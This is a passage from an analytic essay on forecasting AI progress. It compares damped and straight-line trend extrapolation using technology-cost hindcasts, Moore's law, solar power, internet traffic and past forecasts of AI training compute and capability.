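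Pauses this short barely affect a yearly growth rate. If a trend of 5x a year stopped for 11 days and then resumed at the same pace, growth for that year would be about 4.8x, and everything afterwards would arrive 11 days late. Pauses would have to add up to almost 16 months to reduce five years of growth from 3,125x to 377x, the damped forecast at φ = 0.9.

Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft still reached a record of more than $210 billion in the quarter that included the August pause and most of the September one. But the pauses show that a developer can stop its most advanced training immediately, for reasons that can't be seen in spending data. A longer halt, imposed by a government or agreed between developers, might lead investors to delay the next round of construction. Fitzgerald makes his $1 trillion estimate for 2027 conditional on no serious "pacing" of the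 AI market.

A forecaster could model this risk as a small yearly chance of a long pause, followed by a return to the old growth rate. That would lower the expected path without making growth fade toward zero. A damped trend fits better if a halt would also destroy the financing behind the growth.

### Persistent and accelerating growth

Momentum is a reason to keep φ close to 1, but not to forecast a rising growth rate. In the reinvestment model, the growth rate rises only if the return on each dollar keeps rising or developers keep increasing the share they reinvest. The large cloud companies invested a larger share of their cash flow in 2026, but that share is now above 100%, so further increases would require ever more outside money.

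AI research done by AI systems is the main candidate for a cause of progress that could keep strengthening. *AI in 2030* treats it as a way for progress to exceed its projections, but leaves it out of the baseline because it assumes that new algorithms also need more compute. The effect would have to be very large to replace growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that research labour would have to grow 8.4x a year to make up for slower compute growth. If staff grew 1.6x a year, AI systems would have to multiply each researcher's output by about 5.3 every year. A single large jump in productivity would raise capability sooner but wouldn't sustain that rate of growth.

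When the causes push in the same direction as a trend, Armstrong and Collopy's rules balance its long-run slope against its recent one. For METR's time horizon, weighting the two equally gives growth of 7.8x a year, the same as treating half of the recent excess as temporary. Using the full recent rate of 17x requires a reason to think that whatever sped up progress in 2024 will persist. Reinforcement learning is an obvious explanation for the change, but Ord argues that the compute used for it can't keep growing faster than total compute.

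## How technology trends sustained by investment have behaved

The argument from momentum relies heavily on Moore's law, a single technology with an unusually long run of success. Several research groups have tested larger samples by forecasting the costs of dozens of technologies from the data available at past dates, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. In these hindcasts, cost trends show little sign of fading within about ten years. But training compute is a quantity that developers buy, not a cost, and trends in quantities have been less steady.

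### Hindcasts of falling costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly unit costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly improving. Of these, 39 were chemicals such as PVC. The others included transistors, hard drives, solar modules, DNA sequencing and beer. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + shock

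The forecast is a straight line on a log scale. Its slope is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. A shock moves the cost permanently, so after a bad year the forecast starts from the new, higher cost and continues at the old slope.

For each technology, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift from five yearly changes and forecast the cost for up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the starting date forward a year and repeated this, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Many of these overlap, so Farmer and Lafond judged statistical significance by running the same procedure on simulated data.

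If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, the model implies:

expected squared error after τ years = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which affects every year of the forecast. (A correction for small samples multiplies the whole expression when K is also an estimate.) The two terms are equal when τ = m, and for larger τ most of the expected squared error comes from the estimated drift. This gives some support to Armstrong and colleagues' advice to damp when the forecast period is longer than the available history.

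The actual errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlation between neighbouring years, because a year of fast progress tends to be followed by another. With this correlation included, the model was consistent with the errors at nearly all horizons.

The drift showed little sign of fading. Up to 11 years ahead, the forecasts had no statistically significant bias. At longer horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, but few series were long enough to test this. Using up to 16 yearly changes instead of five also improved accuracy about as much as expected if the drift were constant. If the drift had been fading quickly, the older data would have helped less.

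Energy forecasts, by contrast, have tended to underestimate progress. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made forecasts for six energy technologies from various past dates and compared them with actual costs in 2019. Statistical models did better than experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. One of the researchers cautioned, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the test covered a single period and related technologies, so the errors could share a cause.

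### What damping would have done

None of these hindcasts compared damped with undamped trends. Christodoulos (2011) came closer by applying a modified damped trend to the spread of broadband, but it covers only one technology and measures adoption rather than cost.

Farmer and Lafond's model does allow a rough calculation. They found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier. Their fitted line implies that a technology whose cost falls 7% a year has yearly shocks of about 7%. For such a technology, the expected squared errors ten years ahead, including the correlation between neighbouring years, are:

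| Yearly changes used to estimate the drift | Straight line (multiples of K²) | Damped, φ = 0.9 (multiples of K²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 46 |
| 16 | 29 | 39 |

With φ = 0.9, a ten-year damped forecast includes the equivalent of only 5.9 years of trend. When the drift is estimated from just five yearly changes, the estimate is so noisy that damping slightly improves the forecast. With 16 changes, damping increases the squared error by a third. Damping does the most harm when the trend is strong relative to its noise. For transistors, whose log cost fell by 0.50 a year with yearly shocks of 0.24, damping would double the expected squared error even with five changes.

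The calculation assumes a constant drift, so it leaves out the possibility of a break in the trend, which is the main reason to damp. It does show that ordinary noise is a poor reason to damp a strong trend with a long record. This finding does not extend to trends with records as short as that of METR's recent measurements.

### Costs when production slows

Farmer and Lafond's model contains no investment at all. Time passes and costs fall. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had earlier compared this assumption with others on 62 technologies, using records of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas, including:

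- **Moore's law**, in a general form: cost falls by a constant percentage each year.
- **Wright's law:** cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.
- **Goddard's law:** cost depends on how much the industry produces in a year, because of economies of scale.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did almost as well. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

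Moore's law and Wright's law performed almost equally because production had grown roughly exponentially in nearly every case. In data from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), for example, the log price of solar modules fell by 0.121 a year while the log of their cumulative production rose by 0.318. The ratio of these rates, 0.38, means that each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by 23%. The two laws make the same forecast as long as both rates stay constant.

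In a further test on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues used the actual future production figures in the Wright's law forecasts. Even with this advantage, those forecasts were only slightly better than the ones from Moore's law.

The laws give different answers if production stops growing. Nagy and colleagues say that their database has too few such cases to tell them apart. So the hindcasts can't show what happens to costs when investment slows. The solar figures do show how much depends on the answer:

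| Solar module production over ten years | Price fall under Moore's law (%) | Price fall under Wright's law (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing on trend | 70 | 70 |
| Stays at today's yearly level | 70 | 45 |
| Halves and stays there | 70 | 33 |

Even under Wright's law, a collapse in production doesn't stop progress, because cumulative production can't fall. Factories that make half as many solar panels as before still add to the total. Progress slows gradually as each year's output becomes a smaller share of the total.

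Cumulative production also smooths out booms and busts in yearly output. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the yearly changes in the log of magnesium production have a standard deviation of 0.63, so output could easily come close to doubling or halving in a year. The standard deviation is 0.21 for cumulative production and 0.09 for the cost of magnesium. Lafond and colleagues also cite research that found some technologies improved greatly with little or no growth in production, which fits Moore's law better than Wright's.

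### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised the expected doubling time to about two years. This halved the slope on a log scale, and the industry stayed close to the new slope for decades.

Damping the original trend in 1975 would have correctly predicted a slowdown but missed the continued growth that followed. With φ = 0.9, the forecast would never have exceeded nine more doublings, and at one doubling every two years chips would have passed that limit in about 18 years. A lower but constant growth rate worked much better than one that faded toward zero.

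The chip industry needed more and more research to keep chip density growing at the same rate. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats that growth rate as research effort multiplied by research productivity. Between 1971 and 2014, density grew by a steady 35% or so a year while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or almost 7% a year.

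If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, growth in chip density would have slowed from 35% a year to about 21% after ten years and 9% after 43 years, but it would never have reached zero. This estimate assumes that growth is proportional to effort and that gains become harder to find as chips get denser, as in the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for algorithms.

Moore's law is good evidence that rising investment can sustain a steady trend for four decades. But the investment had to rise by only about 7% a year, which a growing industry can afford for a long time. The four largest cloud companies planned to increase their spending by 77% in 2026. At that rate, it would rise more than 17-fold in five years.

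Whether Moore's law has continued since 2015 depends on the measure, and growth in speed has slowed most. According to John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture*, the performance of a single processor rose 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% from 2003 to 2011, 12% from 2011 to 2015 and 3.5% from 2015 to 2018. This looks much like a damped trend. Chipmakers could no longer raise clock speeds without overheating the chips, and putting several processors on one chip helped only with work that could be divided among them.

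Transistor density held up better. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a test by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. The counts for 2014 to 2018 all fell within the forecast's prediction intervals. But four years is a short test, and counts can stay within such intervals even if growth slows considerably. Intel fell years behind schedule with its 10-nanometre process while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC kept introducing denser ones, so a forecast for Intel would have failed even though one for the leading manufacturer succeeded.

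Cost is the most disputed measure. Some engineers argue that the cost of a single transistor stopped falling in the early 2010s, but Intel denied this. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance, the more relevant measure for AI, kept improving. Designers achieved part of that gain by specialising chips for the arithmetic that AI uses, so the trend continued after one of its original causes had ended.

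### Solar power

Solar power is the best-known case of overly cautious forecasts. Throughout the 2010s, the main scenarios in the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* showed annual solar installations staying roughly flat. By industry counts, annual installations rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 140 in 2020. The agency says its scenarios explore the effects of given policies and are not forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

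Cost projections were no better. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar system costs for 2010 to 2020, made by nine teams that model energy and the economy. On average, the teams expected costs to fall 2.6% a year, and none expected as much as 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year. By 2020 the average projection was almost four times too high, and even a projection of 6% a year would have been 2.7 times too high.

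Part of the problem was that many of the models included floor costs, levels below which the price could never fall, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for such floors. A damped log trend also has a floor, which is 39% of the starting cost when costs are falling 10% a year and φ = 0.9. Solar modules fell from about $1,910 a watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, and would have passed many such floors.

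*Clean technology cost projections* notes that many recent projections for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic.

Forecasting installations as a straight line would have failed as well, in the opposite direction. The industry installed about 1.4 gigawatts in 2005, so installations grew about 65% a year up to 2010. Different treatments of that trend give these forecasts:

| Forecast made in 2010 | Installations in 2020 (gigawatts) |
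|---|---|
| Flat | 17 |
| Damped, φ = 0.8 | 100 |
| Damped, φ = 0.9 | 330 |
| Straight line | 2,600 |
| Actual | about 140 |

The flat forecast was too low by a factor of eight, and the straight-line forecast was too high by a factor of almost 19. Generous subsidies in Germany, Spain and Italy had driven much of the earlier growth, and governments later cut them. This is a single case with a starting date at the end of a boom, but damping should help in cases like it.

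Solar energy, which has a longer record, needed milder damping. Farmer and Lafond noted that global solar energy use had grown 42.5% a year between 1983 and 2013, and that at this rate it would supply 20% of all energy by 2027. They presented this as an extrapolation without reliable error estimates. Solar generation then grew roughly 15-fold between 2013 and 2024, or 28% a year, while the old trend implied a 49-fold increase. A damped trend with φ = 0.94 would have come close to the actual figure.

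Solar costs fell faster than their long-run trend of about 10% a year, while growth in the quantity of solar power slowed. A forecaster would have needed to damp the trend in quantity but not the trend in cost.

Falling costs also let solar installations grow much faster than investment. Between 2010 and 2020, installations rose about 23% a year and the cost of each unit fell 15% a year, so total spending rose only about 5% a year. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth in installations. It accounts for well over half of the growth in compute for frontier AI training runs, whose cost has risen about 2.5x a year. Solar installations could therefore keep growing on flat budgets much more easily than training compute could.

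### Internet traffic and fibre

In the late 1990s, telecommunications executives and the US Department of Commerce repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5x a year. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, then at AT&T Labs, found that traffic had grown about that fast only in 1995 and 1996. From 1997 it roughly doubled every year. At that rate, traffic grew about 8x over three years, while the claim implied about 2,000x.

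Companies laid far more fibre than they needed, and US telecommunications firms then cut their capital spending by roughly half between 2000 and 2003. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest network operators, went bankrupt in 2002.

Internet traffic doubled in each of the two years in which spending was falling. In *Internet traffic growth* (2003), Odlyzko estimated that US backbone networks carried 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 and 80,000–140,000 at the end of 2002. Growth later slowed to 50–60% a year by 2008 on Odlyzko's estimates, a little under two thirds of the earlier rate on a log scale.

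For a forecaster in 2000, the 1995–96 trend in internet traffic was useless for predicting later traffic. The trend since 1997 worked well for several years, even though internet traffic was a much younger series than the telephone circuits that Fildes and colleagues had studied. No trend in spending would have worked, because spending fell.

Traffic could grow because it depended on the network that past investment had built rather than on current investment. Most of the cables already in the ground were unused, and newer equipment could add capacity without any digging by sending more wavelengths of light through each fibre. The bankruptcies wiped out shareholders and many lenders, but other companies took over the networks and sold capacity cheaply.

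The same difference between flow and stock applies to AI chips. Suppose the computing power sold annually has been growing 2.5x a year, and no chips are retired. If spending on chips halved next year and stayed there, while price-performance kept improving 1.35x a year, installed computing power would still grow about 1.4x in each of the next two years. Developers could also keep enlarging their biggest runs for some time by giving them a larger share of that stock.

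A bust in AI would probably leave less useful capacity behind than the fibre bust did, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, while cables can carry traffic for decades. Developers would also need revenue to pay for electricity and staff, and they can postpone training more easily than serving customers. Installed capacity would soften the effect of a collapse in spending but wouldn't keep training compute growing 5x a year.

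### Quantities and S-curves

Solar installations and internet traffic both slowed after their fastest years, and such slowdowns seem to be common in trends that measure quantities. Farmer and Lafond suggest that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. Wind power's growth changed sharply around 1988. According to Way and colleagues, nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar, wind and batteries have in recent decades. It then levelled off, so a forecast made in 1980 from its production data would have been far too high.

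In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) studied 120 histories of technology adoption. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, slows as adoption spreads, and flattens at a ceiling. On a log scale, its growth rate fades toward zero, as a damped trend's does. The curve that best predicted data left out of the fit was asymmetric, meaning its slowdown didn't mirror its take-off.

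This favours damping forecasts of quantities, with two reservations. Wagenvoort kept only technologies that had completed most of their S-curve, which guaranteed that growth had slowed in every series. The sample can therefore be used to study how growth slows, but not how often it slows within a given number of years. He also found that the standard ways of fitting an S-curve set the ceiling too low, sometimes even after the technology has covered 30% of the curve. Forecasts that use recent data to set the ceiling can therefore be as cautious as those for solar power.

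Correcting for this still leaves much uncertainty. Wagenvoort's median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today. His 90% interval runs from 13,000 to 470,000, a factor of 36. Training compute is even harder to forecast, because nobody knows how much of it people will eventually want, and forecasters can't estimate a ceiling from the size of an existing market.

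### The missing failures

Most technologies with long records are ones that stayed in production. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, which excludes products that failed early. Lafond and colleagues point out that their database comes from published experience curves rather than a representative sample. Researchers are more likely to publish a curve for a technology that improved.

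How Farmer and Lafond selected technologies could matter more. They dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the full record showed no statistically significant improvement, but a forecaster at an earlier date wouldn't have had the full record. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then stalled or rose could fail this test, and dropping it would also remove the forecasts that the change in trend would have made wrong. The 13 include crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data.

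Nuclear power also had heavy investment and official support, but for several decades forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. Way and colleagues report that the cost of carbon capture has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use, despite significant effort. They also report that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant, and that only a select group improves exponentially.

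Computing hardware clearly belongs to that group, so a forecaster should compare it with technologies that had already improved for a decade or more at the time of the forecast, not with the average technology. The hindcasts come fairly close to this comparison, but they leave out technologies that improved for as long and then stalled badly enough to fail the test.

The sample also contains nothing that grew as fast as training compute, which increases 4–5x a year. The fastest to improve, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3x cheaper each year, and transistors became about 1.65x cheaper. The price-performance of AI chips improves 1.35x a year, well within the sample's range.

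## How straight-line and cautious forecasts of AI have fared

Past forecasts of AI are a more direct test than forecasts of other technologies, though few are old enough to check. The best-known straight-line forecast of training compute was far too high, but straight-line forecasts of capability have lately been too low.

### The compute trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5x a year. OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days to train. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind presented in October 2017, took about 300,000 times as much, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

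OpenAI expected costs to limit the trend eventually but did not claim to know when. It thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 5.4 years after AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI estimates from GPT-4's hardware and training time that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and labels the figure low-precision.

A forecaster in 2017 could have started from AlphaGo Zero, which held the record for training compute, or from a trend line through many models, which ran well below it. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) took the trend-line approach. Its line projected a model of 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Extended back at the same growth rate, the line gives 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP for October 2017, about a fiftieth of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

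The table compares forecasts from both starting points with the estimate for GPT-4. The damping factors apply per year, and the last row halves the slope, as the Theta method does.

| Forecast for March 2023 | From AlphaGo Zero (FLOP) | Error | From the lower trend line (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (11.5x a year) | 8.4 × 10^28 | 4,000 times too high | 1.6 × 10^27 | 78 times too high |
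| Damped, φ = 0.9 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 100 times too high | 4.1 × 10^25 | 2 times too high |
| Damped, φ = 0.8 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7 times too high | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 times too low |
| Half the slope (3.4x a year) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 5 times too high | 2.2 × 10^24 | 10 times too low |

The straight line did worst from either starting level, by more than any plausible error in the GPT-4 estimate could explain. The right amount of damping is less clear because it depends on the starting level. From AlphaGo Zero, even φ = 0.8 damped too little, while from the lower line φ = 0.9 came close and φ = 0.8 damped too much. Changing the starting level shifts each forecast by a factor of 50, more than switching between the two damping factors does.

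Damping also gets the later years wrong. A damped forecast starting from AlphaGo Zero, with a φ of about 0.7, would have matched GPT-4's training compute exactly, but that forecast has a ceiling of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, ten times the ceiling.

Growth in compute had dropped to a lower rate and stayed there. Epoch AI found that compute growth among models that ranked in the ten largest at release slowed around 2018 to 4.2x a year, with a 90% interval from 3.6x to 4.9x. On a log scale, that is 59% of OpenAI's slope. The date of the change is uncertain, and the estimate excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master because those two alone distort the trend. Including them lowers the later rate to 3.3x.

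The cause of the slowdown is unclear. Epoch AI suggests that early deep learning experiments were small for the hardware available, so developers could scale them up quickly. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. If so, the 2018 trend included a one-time period of catching up with the available hardware.

The lower rate has held since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Growth never came close to stopping in the longer record either. OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years until 2012, and that the periods when interest in AI collapsed had little effect.

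### Starting again in 2020

A forecaster who revised the 2018 forecast when GPT-3 appeared could have made a different mistake. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had taken two and a half years earlier. The record appeared to be growing only 1.3x a year because AlphaGo Zero, the starting point, was an outlier. Extending that rate would have put the largest model of March 2023 at 7 × 10^23 FLOP, one-thirtieth of what GPT-4 used.

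Using many models would have avoided this. Epoch AI calculated the growth rates a forecaster could have estimated from models released between 2010 and June 2020. Compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models, which include highly cited and widely used ones, and 6.9x a year for the ten largest. The next table projects both rates forward from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP and adds damping.

| Forecast made in mid-2020 | Error for GPT-4, March 2023 | Error for Grok 4, July 2025 |
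|---|---|---|
| 6.9x a year, straight line | 3.1 times too high | 12 times too high |
| 6.9x a year, φ = 0.9 | 1.2 times too high | 1.2 times too low |
| 6.9x a year, φ = 0.8 | 2 times too low | 9 times too low |
| 3.2x a year, straight line | 2.7 times too low | 4.3 times too low |
| 3.2x a year, φ = 0.9 | 4.9 times too low | 21 times too low |

This is the best result for damping in the AI record. Mildly damping the growth rate of the largest models would have given forecasts within about 20% of both later models, which is probably less than the error in the estimates themselves. Forecasts that damped the rate for notable models would have been far too low, because that rate was too low even before damping.

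A forecast of constant 4.2x annual growth from GPT-3 would have done about as well, with errors of factors of 1.3 and 1.1, though nobody could have estimated that rate in 2020. The two forecasts agree up to 2025 and then diverge, because growth in the damped forecast is below 3x a year by 2026. The size of the newest models should therefore show which forecast is more accurate.

### The warning of 2022

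Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued within two months of OpenAI's post that growth at the pace of the 2018 trend would quickly become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated that at the cloud prices of the time, the largest model on the trend line would cost as much as the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility by October 2022, and more than total US output by June 2026. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still exceed US output by May 2027.

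Lohn and Musser also expected chip shortages and, above all, difficulty splitting one training run across thousands of processors. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and that the slowdown might already have begun, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend line implied.

They were right that growth of 11.5x a year couldn't last. If Epoch AI's date is correct, it had ended about four years before they wrote. They were less accurate in expecting progress to depend more on algorithms and specialised applications than on scaling up compute, which kept growing 4–5x a year.

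Their own examples show how quickly the sizes they thought difficult arrived. They estimated that a model with a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. GPT-4 used roughly 240,000 just over a year later. For a model of 100 trillion parameters they estimated a cost above $2 billion, which they called affordable for a nation-state. The hardware they assigned to it implies about 4.9 million petaflop/s-days. A single company exceeded that with Grok 4, at 5.8 million, three and a half years after the warning. (Neither comparison says anything about how many parameters the real models have.)

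Lohn and Musser wrote that growth would probably slow rather than end abruptly, but they did not say what rate it would slow to. Growth of either 1.5x or 5x a year would have fitted their forecast. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* described compute as growing more slowly in the early 2020s, which was still compatible with either rate.

Growth in AI chip sales has since dropped in a similar way, falling at once to about half its earlier slope on a log scale and then holding steady. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew about 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Extending the 2023 rate for two years gives 36-fold growth, but actual growth was about six-fold. Damping at φ = 0.8 gives 13-fold, still about twice the actual figure. A single year of growth during a surge was a poor basis for either forecast.

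### Closed models

It is hard to tell whether compute growth has slowed since Grok 4, because the leading companies rarely publish the figures. Grok 4 remains the largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known. The mildly damped forecast from 2020 gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Constant growth gives 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP for the same month at 4.2x a year, and 7.2 × 10^27 at 5x.

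Outside estimates of compute may be too rough to show which of these forecasts was closest. When a developer reveals too little about its hardware or data, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is more than the gap between the first two forecasts. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, and it gives no compute estimate for several of them, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. Estimates inferred from benchmark scores also can't be used to test whether compute drives capability.

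The trend clearly broke at one company, OpenAI, whose earlier models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, which it estimates at about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Extending growth of 5x a year from GPT-4 would therefore have given a forecast at least 15 times too high for OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, while a forecast for the largest model from any company held up well.

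The comparison also shows why a compute forecast can't be used as a capability forecast. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-4.5 scores about 138. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute still rose, by Epoch AI's account, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, but more of it went to work other than one final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates all the compute that each large developer uses. Those estimates may become a better series to forecast, though they can't show how large any single run was.

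### Time horizons in 2025

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon METR puts at 60 minutes. METR's long-run trend then had a doubling time of 207 days. Claude Opus 4.5 followed in late November, 273 days later, which allows for 1.32 doublings:

60 minutes × 2^(273/207) = 150 minutes

METR measured a time horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Damping would have made the forecast worse, lowering it to 138 minutes at φ = 0.9 a year and 127 at φ = 0.8. The damping factor hardly matters over nine months, and almost all of the error came from the forecast's slope. The horizon had to double every 113 days to rise from 60 minutes to 320 in that time.

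The choice of starting date for the trend explains most of this. METR's doubling time is 131 days when fitted from 2023, which gives 254 minutes, and 89 days when fitted from 2024, which gives 503 minutes. The measured value lay between these two figures and well above the one from the long trend. Neither figure is a fair hindcast, because both fits come from the January 2026 revision and already include Opus 4.5.

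METR has also changed how it measures time horizons. It first estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, then raised the estimate to 320 with a new set of tasks in January 2026. In March, a correction to its statistical method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A full 20% reduction would leave Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, still above the straight-line forecast. However, the lower end of the interval is only slightly above the forecast, and the starting value of 60 minutes also has a margin of error.

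These forecasts are harder to test against later models. METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it reported Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as at least 16 hours. This ceiling favours damped forecasts, because when the tests can't register further progress, the measured trend flattens even if real progress doesn't slow.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

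The ECI allows a longer test. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, a gain of 9.6 points a year. Continuing at that pace gives a forecast of about 159 for September 2026. Damping the trend with φ = 0.9 a year lowers the forecast to about 157, and φ = 0.8 lowers it to about 155. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 or 167, depending on the edition of the index. The straight-line forecast was therefore about 8 points too low, and the damped forecasts were about 10 and 12 points too low.

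Forecasts from other dates had the same kind of error but very different sizes. These all draw a line from GPT-4 to the best model at the time, using the scores in one edition from Epoch AI:

| Date of forecast | Best model then | Slope (points a year) | Straight line for September 2026 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 137 | 136 | 135 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 9.3 | 159 | 157 | 155 |
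| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 9.9 | 161 | 160 | 158 |

Forecasts made six months apart differed by 22 points. In June 2024 the best score had barely moved for over a year, and a forecaster could not have seen from the data that reasoning models would arrive in September. A longer history would have helped. Epoch AI later extended the index back to December 2021 and estimated that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024. Continuing at that pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score gives about 148, which is still far too low but much closer than 137. The scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

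Measurement error alone probably doesn't account for the misses. The 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from about 121 to 130. Using the low end raises the slope to 12.4 points a year and the December 2024 forecast to 164, which is still below Astra's score. But all three forecasts missed the same speed-up, which came with reasoning models, so they count as one piece of evidence.

They are also easier than a real test would be, because a forecaster in 2024 would not have had these numbers. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks, so GPT-4 has 125.8 in one edition and 126.2 in another. The newest scores are also less precise. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 is about three points wide, while the one for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is more than six.

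### Forecasts by people

Expert panels have also been too cautious about capability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included specialists in fields such as AI and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Some of the questions asked how well AI would do on standard tests by the middle of 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports how much probability each group had given to what happened:

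| Result | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The superforecasters gave these results an average probability of about 10% and the experts about 25%. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, and change their minds slowly. This has worked well on political and economic questions, much as damping has worked for business series. On AI, the experts knew more about what was driving progress and were less surprised, though they also expected less progress than occurred. Four questions about one wave of progress are a small sample, and the participants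 weren't applying a damping factor, so the result supports only the general point that caution made forecasts less accurate here.

Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of AI progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems take over more and more of AI research, which speeds up progress until it becomes explosive in late 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were roughly on schedule. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months.

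The project graded its own forecast, and most of the acceleration it predicted was due after 2025, so the harder part of the forecast is still untested. Even so, AI capability in 2025 was above METR's long-run straight-line trend and below a scenario that assumed accelerating progress.

An accelerating trend is the reverse of a damped one, and its forecasts are just as sensitive to the assumed rate of change. Suppose a time horizon doubles in four months and each further doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to 40 months, at which point the formula gives an infinite horizon. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead, the total is 80 months. Two or three years of noisy data are too little to distinguish 5% from 10%, so an error in the assumed acceleration can shift the forecast by years.

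### Testing damping on AI data

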